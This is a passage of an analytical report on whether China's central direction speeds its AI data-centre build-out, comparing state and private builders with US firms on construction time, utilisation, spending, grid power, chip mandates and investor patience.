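| Galaxy, first phase | Envision (Chinese private) | 120 MW | Within a year | At least 10 |
| Ulanqab campus | VNET (Chinese private) | 221 MW | About 20 months | 11 |
| Large US training clusters | Oracle, Crusoe, OpenAI (US private) | 200 MW | About 15 months | 13 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI (US private) | 200 MW | Six months | 33 |

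The state-led figure comes from China Daily's *Modular builds back AI infrastructure* (2026). That figure covers an expansion of an existing site and stops at the completion inspection, so it leaves out planning and chip installation and testing. The Galaxy figures come from *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* by Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), and the US figures come from Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

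Most large sites in China and the US are built at a similar pace, though xAI builds far faster than anyone else. The times needed to reach full scale also overlap. Envision plans to finish all 800 megawatts of Galaxy by the end of 2027, a little over two years after it started. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for US sites to reach a gigawatt.

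But Chinese sites get less computing power from each megawatt because their chips are less efficient. VNET's campus has about 560 H100e per megawatt by Epoch AI's estimates, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240. Faster construction can't make up for that gap. At those densities, VNET added about 6,000 H100e per month of construction, while a US cluster built at the 15-month pace would add over 16,000.

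Construction times also leave out the wait before construction starts, where China probably has its largest advantage. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 workers on 22 data-centre projects in one zone of Ulanqab, and saw no sign of the local opposition that American builders face. In Virginia, such opposition can end a project. In *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, Hsiao (2026) describes the cancellation of Digital Gateway, a huge project planned by the developer QTS, as a sign that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. DIGITIMES (2026) reports in *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* that grid connections and environmental reviews have delayed other US projects.

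These delays are easy to exaggerate. Responding to a popular claim that half the US data centres due in 2026 were late, SemiAnalysis said its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would finish building that year had moved by only about 1 percent in six months. Its forecast for rented data centres had moved by less than 5 percent. Both accounts can be right, because difficult projects may fail before they enter such a forecast.

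China seems to take an ordinary site from decision to opening faster than the US does, though the quickest US builder is faster still. Central direction explains only part of China's advantage, because private Chinese firms are about as fast as state ones.

### How much of the compute does valuable work?

State-led building does worst on this test. Many centres opened without customers, and some that attracted a few still did little. In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article, Irene and Nick retell a state newspaper's account of a centre more than 20 km outside a western city. Its operator had filled less than half of the racks, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used, so under 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. The newspaper presumably picked a bad case, so this figure isn't an average.

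Private Chinese developers more often have a customer before they start building. Envision is building all four phases of Galaxy to order for two internet companies. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project in Ulanqab in 2020, ran out of capacity there when demand jumped in late 2023, and now operates nearly half of the city's data centres, according to another Caixin Global (2026) report. Private operators also have empty data halls. Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, a mismatch they attribute to the industry having developed to serve small customers rather than a few very large ones.

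American companies also have a lot of compute that isn't used for leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The remaining fifth to two-fifths, most of it American, had not yet been switched on. The five best-resourced US labs probably used less than half of the running compute. Much of the rest was used to serve cloud customers or to select posts and advertisements for social media users.

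By contrast, these chips were mostly idle because they still needed engineering work, rather than because they lacked customers. Rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which would be strange if American owners couldn't find users. No like-for-like utilisation figures exist for the three groups, so this test ranks them but doesn't show how far apart they are.

### Who spends what?

| Spending | Amount | Period |
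|---|---|---|
| Computing by the three state telecom companies | About 75 billion yuan ($11 billion) | A year |
| Draft national plan | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Average year of five |
| ByteDance | Up to $70 billion | 2026, under discussion |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) | First half of 2026 |
| Main Chinese AI companies, including most of the above | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) | 2026 |
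| US data centres | About $800 billion | 2026 |
| World AI capital spending | Nearly $1 trillion | Annual rate, May 2026 |

The draft national plan would equal about 6 percent of world AI capital spending, even if all of it were new money. The 932 billion yuan figure is a forecast from *Examining China's AI Financing* by the research firm Rhodium Group, which adds up spending plans at internet companies, Huawei, the telecom companies, AI labs and data-centre operators. Rhodium expects this spending to grow 103 percent in 2026 and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027.

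Other estimates are close. Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027 (Caixin Global). The bank Nomura estimates total AI investment in China at over a trillion yuan a year (South China Morning Post). By Rhodium's figures, the telecom companies' computing budgets are about 8 percent of the Chinese total. ByteDance could account for as much as half, since it raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent in the spring (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

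The rows of the table overlap, so adding them would count some projects several times. The telecom companies' budgets may already include part of the draft plan, since those companies would run most of its data centres. If ByteDance rents a hall from VNET, VNET's construction spending and ByteDance's rent pay for the same building. Leasing can also cause double counting, because one company buys the equipment and another pays to use it. The Chinese site Huxiu's digest of Rhodium's report says that 54.3 percent of computing projects involve lease finance.

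The NDRC's forecast also looks less impressive without double counting. Its 4 trillion yuan of new investment in computing networks averages 800 billion a year to 2030, less than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026 alone. The two totals may cover different things, but most of the NDRC's sum could be spending that companies had already planned.

### Power, land and networks

One argument for central direction is that a government can plan computing projects together with the grid, roads and fibre they need. A private company can buy chips, but it can't easily plan a power line across three provinces, and its project may have to wait for somebody else to build the infrastructure.

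The best evidence for central direction is China's investment in its power grid. Everlyn and colleagues report that the state grid companies plan to spend over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030, up 40 percent on the previous five years. That is roughly $149 billion a year, more than all the AI spending in Rhodium's forecast. Most of the new grid will serve factories, homes and cars, but the investment means that a data centre rarely has to wait for power.

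One objection to central direction is that planners choose poor sites. The NDRC justified moving data centres west partly by saying that electricity can be 70 percent of their operating costs. Irene and Nick of ChinaTalk point out that operating costs exclude the chips and the building. A colleague of theirs estimates that electricity makes up about 5 percent of a large AI site's total cost over three years. On that estimate, halving the power price would save about 2.5 percent of the total, which the owner would lose if the remote location left the chips idle for an extra nine days a year. Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report placed 87.5 percent of data-centre workers in north, east and south China.

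Coordination between provinces is also weaker than the plan suggests. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes how a signal from Beijing sends local governments into the same sectors at once. Dozens of governments then duplicate each other's work. Many of the data centres they proposed in 2023 and 2024 were outside the west, and builders or officials have since scrapped over 100. Local officials change posts every three to five years, which adds to their hurry to build.

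China's latest five-year plan makes a "unified national market" a core aim, partly to stop local governments from outbidding each other with subsidies, according to DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the US think tank RAND. They also warn that more central control could suppress the local experiments behind earlier successes.

### Buyers for immature chips

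The state can also give Chinese chips the users they need to improve by pressing companies to buy them. Feng reported that ByteDance gave a larger share of its 2026 budget to Chinese chips partly in response to Beijing's wishes. In December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) described all three companies as moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers.

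However, the December shift is poor evidence for state direction. Nvidia had stopped shipping its approved chips to China two weeks earlier, and new US rules had restricted access to rented ones, so the companies would have needed Chinese chips whatever Beijing wanted. The spring decision is somewhat better evidence, although ByteDance was also worried about losing access to foreign suppliers.

Forcing users to adopt weak chips also imposes costs, mainly for rewriting software, that do not appear in government budgets. DiPippo and colleagues argue that such mandates spread the cost of industrial policy across companies in ways that are hard to measure. A policy can therefore look cheap even if it slows down the firms it is meant to help.

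The argument for guaranteed demand is strongest if users would eventually have to switch to domestic chips anyway, because a company that loses six months now may benefit from the experience once foreign chips are unavailable. The argument is weakest when officials keep out better chips that are available, as with the H200s in Hong Kong.

### Patience with losses

A state doesn't have to show a profit every year, so it can fund a new industry that loses money for a decade. Chinese governments have set up investment vehicles called guidance funds, which have nominal lives of 15 to 20 years. The funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of committed capital by the end of 2024, according to Wang. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of the money went to AI-related firms.

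China's national investment funds have a 20-year horizon, but Wang estimates that it often shrinks to three to five years in practice. The national funds pass their money to regional funds, which pass it on to private investors, and the managers at each stage want results sooner. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target. Local governments often also require a company to reinvest in the area, which protects local business but can put a laboratory or data centre in the wrong place.

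Tolerating losses can also keep bad companies in business. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that 30 percent of Chinese industrial firms ran at a loss in 2025. The commission advises the US Congress and tends to take a critical view of China. The losses also came during a slump, so subsidies may not have caused them.

The bigger problem for this argument is that American investors have recently been more patient than the Chinese state. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while all Chinese AI start-ups together raised $16 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The figures come from different datasets, but that can't explain a tenfold gap. DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that money wasn't the company's problem, now says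 it can't afford to train the largest models, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

Revenue from the AI labs covers less than 8 percent of what Chinese companies are spending on infrastructure. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. State money may not fill this gap, since Rhodium expects more aggressive public investment to go to chips rather than leading labs.

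American investors could lose patience too. Free cash flow at five of the largest US companies fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they have borrowed heavily to keep building. If lenders lose confidence, a government that keeps paying would have a real advantage, though this has not yet been tested.

### Overriding rival uses

Markets spread chips over many competitors. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical, and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained that they wasted computing power. A government can tell some users to stop, which no company can do to its rivals. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher and political adviser, who wanted the state to concentrate resources as it had for China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

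To concentrate computing power in a few firms, the state would also have to know which firms to deny it to. In July 2023, officials picked six companies to lead work on national standards for language models: Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba. The list did not include ByteDance, which now handles most of China's AI use, or DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded that year. Choosing firms to write standards is not the same as giving them all the chips, but if Beijing had used the same list to concentrate computing power, it would probably have left the labs that later did best without enough of it.

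Wang reports that the wasteful competition also cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent. The state mostly leaves AI to private firms. DiPippo and colleagues write that state companies keep heavy, security-sensitive industries while private firms lead in fast-moving fields such as AI and electric vehicles.

### When has direction worked before?

Electric vehicles are the best case for China's central direction. Subsidies, tax breaks and easy local licences helped create about 500 ventures between 2015 and 2019. When the subsidies began to shrink in 2020, roughly 400 closed. The survivors had learned to make cars very cheaply, and Wang reports that BYD sold about 38 percent more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. The state had subsidised many competitors and let most of them fail, rather than choosing BYD in advance.

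The chip industry has done less well. The Big Fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, about 687 billion in total. It supported SMIC, YMTC (a memory maker) and several producers of chipmaking tools. Without companies like these, China might have no way to make AI chips today. But twelve years after the fund began, China's factories still lag well behind the leaders and lack the most advanced machines.

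| | Electric vehicles | Advanced AI chips | Data-centre buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | About 500 ventures | Very few advanced factories | More than 70 operators |
| Technology | Known, and buyers could compare cars | Known abroad, but Chinese firms must rediscover much of it | Known |
| Key inputs | Several suppliers | Advanced lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML | Mostly Chinese, apart from the best chips |

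Central direction seems to work when many companies compete to improve a well-understood technology and can replace any supplier that fails to deliver. More money then funds more attempts, and the best survive the competition. In advanced chipmaking, there are few attempts, and the lack of a single machine can hold up all of them.

AI capacity falls between the two cases. Buildings, cooling and power equipment resemble electric cars, which fits the speed of construction in Inner Mongolia, but the chips inside the buildings do not. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Chinese carmakers might have done well with smaller subsidies, but the pattern matches where the AI build-out has moved fast and where it has stalled.

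### What if China could buy the same chips?

A direct comparison with the United States is biased against central direction, because export controls restrict Chinese companies but not American ones. Slow growth in China's AI capacity could mean that central direction fails, or that it works but the controls outweigh its benefits.

Spending patterns support the second explanation at least in part. In 2025, when Tencent couldn't get the chips it wanted, spending on AI infrastructure in China grew by 33 percent, according to Rhodium. For 2026, when Chinese factories supplied more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to get, Rhodium forecast growth of 103 percent. Chip supply changed far more between those two years than Beijing's methods did. Demand for AI also surged, so chip supply doesn't explain all of the faster growth, but growth in either year is weak evidence of whether central direction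 works.

Export controls explain a shortage of chips better than they explain idle machines, because a shortage should make owners use the chips they have more fully. Data centres that sit idle during a shortage therefore suggest poor planning, unless they contain unsuitable chips because of the controls.

Comparing state and private builders within China avoids part of the problem, since both face the same US rules. Such comparisons suggest that both build at similar speeds, and that private firms are better at finding customers. But private firms also choose the most promising projects. Alibaba designs its own chips and can use data centres abroad, while a county government may have built its centre mainly to attract jobs. Private firms' better results could come from these advantages rather than from their freedom to choose.

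A fairer test would match sites in the same province that opened in the same year with similar chips, and compare how many months each took to rent out 80 percent of its capacity. The state's monitoring platform probably has much of the data. Researchers could also compare provinces before and after Beijing tightened approvals for new data centres. If use rose faster where officials blocked more projects, that would be good evidence that central control can reduce waste.

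Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure only the effect of who owns and plans a data centre. It couldn't separate private building from the state's grid, land and local permits, because every private site in China uses them. Envision built its own wind farms and power line for Galaxy, in a region whose policy is to bring new industry to places with surplus wind power. The company took the commercial risk and the state created favourable conditions, so the speed of construction there is evidence for private investment and state support together, not for either alone.
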